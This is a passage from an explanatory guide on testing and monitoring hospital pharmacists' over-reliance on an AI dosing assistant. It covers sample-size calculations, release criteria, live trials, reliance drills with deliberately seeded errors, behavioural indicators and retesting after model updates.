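Ruling out a loss in the acceptance of right doses can take more pharmacists than detecting the improvement. If pharmacists accept about 90% of right doses under both wordings, the hospital needs about 565 judgments of right doses in each group to rule out a 5-point loss. If each pharmacist judges 16 right doses and ρ is again 0.1, each group needs 89 pharmacists. Few hospitals have that many, so several that use the same assistant would have to run the test together.

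Before anyone sees the results, the team should agree on a rule for release, for example:

- The 95% interval for the change in acceptance of wrong doses lies entirely below zero.
- The 95% interval for the change in acceptance of right doses rules out a loss of more than 5 points.
- With the hospital's own orders and harm values, the expected harm is lower than under the current wording.

The third condition rules out a message that passes the first two but does slightly more harm than good. If the new wording fails, the hospital keeps the current one. The writer can look at which seeded errors pharmacists missed and revise the message.

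This rule is strict, and even the disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested would fail the second condition. Each group made only about 200 judgments on the logic questions, and about half of them came with right advice. Even if every judgment with right advice had counted, the 95% interval for the change in acceptance of right advice would run from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 18. A hospital might reasonably accept weaker evidence for a short line that is easy to remove, but it should be less lenient with a message that encourages pharmacists to check less.

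### Trying the wording on real orders

People in a controlled test know they are being watched, and they don't have a night shift's workload to finish. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts reading pathology images, found that their assessments moved moderately toward the AI's advice, and more so under time pressure. A message that works in the test might therefore be less effective on a busy night shift. Putting a time limit on part of the test would give an early indication of whether it is.

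In the live trial, the hospital can again assign pharmacists at random to the current or new wording, this time for several weeks. Senior pharmacists would review a random sample of both released and queried orders without knowing which wording the original pharmacist had seen. The team should compare the first weeks with the last to check whether pharmacists had become habituated to the wording.

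A live trial is much better at detecting under-reliance than over-reliance. Nearly all standard adult doses are right, so about 580 orders per group would provide the 565 judgments of right doses, before any allowance for repeated judgments by the same person. To collect 270 wrong doses, the hospital would need about 9,000 orders per group, and someone would have to review them all. The trial can show whether queries and delays have risen too much, but it will rarely show whether pharmacists catch more errors.

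### Reliance drills

An organization can keep measuring over-reliance after release by continuing to seed errors. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose exercises in which an organization discreetly puts mistakes into an AI's advice and observes whether people notice. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that many companies send their own staff. They did not test whether the drills improve decisions.

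Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A fair drill therefore needs an error that most pharmacists avoid when they work without the assistant. The hospital can check this in its earlier results.

Seeding errors at work is riskier than seeding them in a classroom. Hunter and colleagues suggest several safeguards, which a pharmacy might apply like this:

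| Risk | Safeguard in the proposal | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake causes real harm | Assess the risk first, stop the drill before harm occurs, and correct any harm afterward | Use an invented patient, and have the software block the order from leaving the pharmacy |
| The drill coincides with an emergency | Time drills to avoid emergencies, or let staff suspend them | Let the pharmacist in charge switch off all drills |
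| People start rejecting good advice | Debrief them after each drill | Also include invented orders with right doses |
| Staff become anxious about being tricked | Monitor morale | Tell staff that drills take place, and report results for the whole team |

The invented orders with correct doses are an addition to the proposal. Without them, a pharmacist could pass the drill by rejecting every dose. The hospital should also tell prescribers about the drills, since a pharmacist who rightly questions a dose may call the prescriber about a patient who doesn't exist.

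Hunter and colleagues recommend a separate training environment when settings are too dangerous or unpredictable for live drills. A training environment is less realistic, but it may be the better choice for a hospital when drugs such as blood thinners are involved.

The debrief can appear as soon as the pharmacist has decided. Nobody has tested this wording:

> "This was a practice order for an invented patient. The suggested dose was wrong because it was based on the kidney test of 3 March. A result from this morning, listed under 'Results from other hospitals', shows reduced function."

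Hunter and colleagues would first warn someone who fails, then send them on a course if the problem continues. But a few drills are weak evidence about one person. A pharmacist who accepts only 20% of wrong doses has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of accepting at least one wrong dose in a set of five drills. The results are more useful for judging the whole team. If many pharmacists miss the same error, the hospital should change the message or the software before it sends anyone on a course.

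### Signs in everyday use

Drills have to be occasional, but the software records every decision. The simplest check is whether pharmacists accept a larger share of the assistant's doses where it is more accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends plotting how often people rely on an AI against how often it is right. Suppose pharmacists accept 96% of the assistant's doses for standard adult orders and 94% of its doses for children. Since it is right on only 63% of children's orders, at least 31 of every 100 would go through with a wrong dose. The hospital could see this from the totals, without reviewing individual orders.

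How people work can also suggest whether they are over-relying on an AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. In a trip-planning task, groups of recordings linked to high over-reliance typically showed five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs. Those linked to low over-reliance showed one to three a minute, along with more editing. People who kept more errors out of their work tended to read the task carefully at the start.

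These are correlations from participants recruited at two universities. A pharmacy would have different signs, perhaps such as releasing a dose within three seconds without opening the kidney test. But an experienced pharmacist may have seen the test a minute earlier, and Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people took did not consistently make them more accurate. Signs like these can help the hospital choose which orders to review, but they don't prove that anyone made a mistake.

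If pharmacists can type questions to the assistant, their messages are another source of evidence. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify how users replied to chatbots in 489,283 real exchanges. When a reply followed a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for evidence or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time and otherwise moved on. The logs don't show whether the user was right, or whether someone who moved on had first checked the answer elsewhere. If pharmacists ask fewer questions after a wording change, the new message may already answer them, or pharmacists may have stopped checking.

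The hospital should record decisions about the dose and the interval separately, along with any edits. It should also split all these results by experience, because an average can hide differences like the one Wolczynski and colleagues found between self-rated experts and other people. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject the AI's wrong advice. If a new message helps newly qualified pharmacists but leads experienced ones to query many more correct doses, the hospital could show it only to the newly qualified. But many hospitals won't have enough pharmacists in each group to be sure that the difference is real.

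### Retesting after an update

A helpful message can start to do more harm than good when the assistant becomes more accurate. Suppose a hospital uses a message that lowers acceptance of wrong doses by 12 points and of right doses by 5, and an update then halves the assistant's error rate on standard adult orders from 3% to 1.5%. On 1,000 orders before the update, the message prevented 72 units of harm and caused about 49. After the update, it prevents only 36 and still causes about 49, so the hospital would do better without it.

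The hospital can do this calculation without testing any pharmacists, as soon as it has run the new version silently on past orders. The answer again assumes that pharmacists will behave as they did before. If the update has also changed the kinds of mistakes the assistant makes, the old seeded errors are no longer a good test. The hospital should then replace them with mistakes from the new version and repeat the controlled comparison, starting with the types of order on which a missed error would do the most harm.
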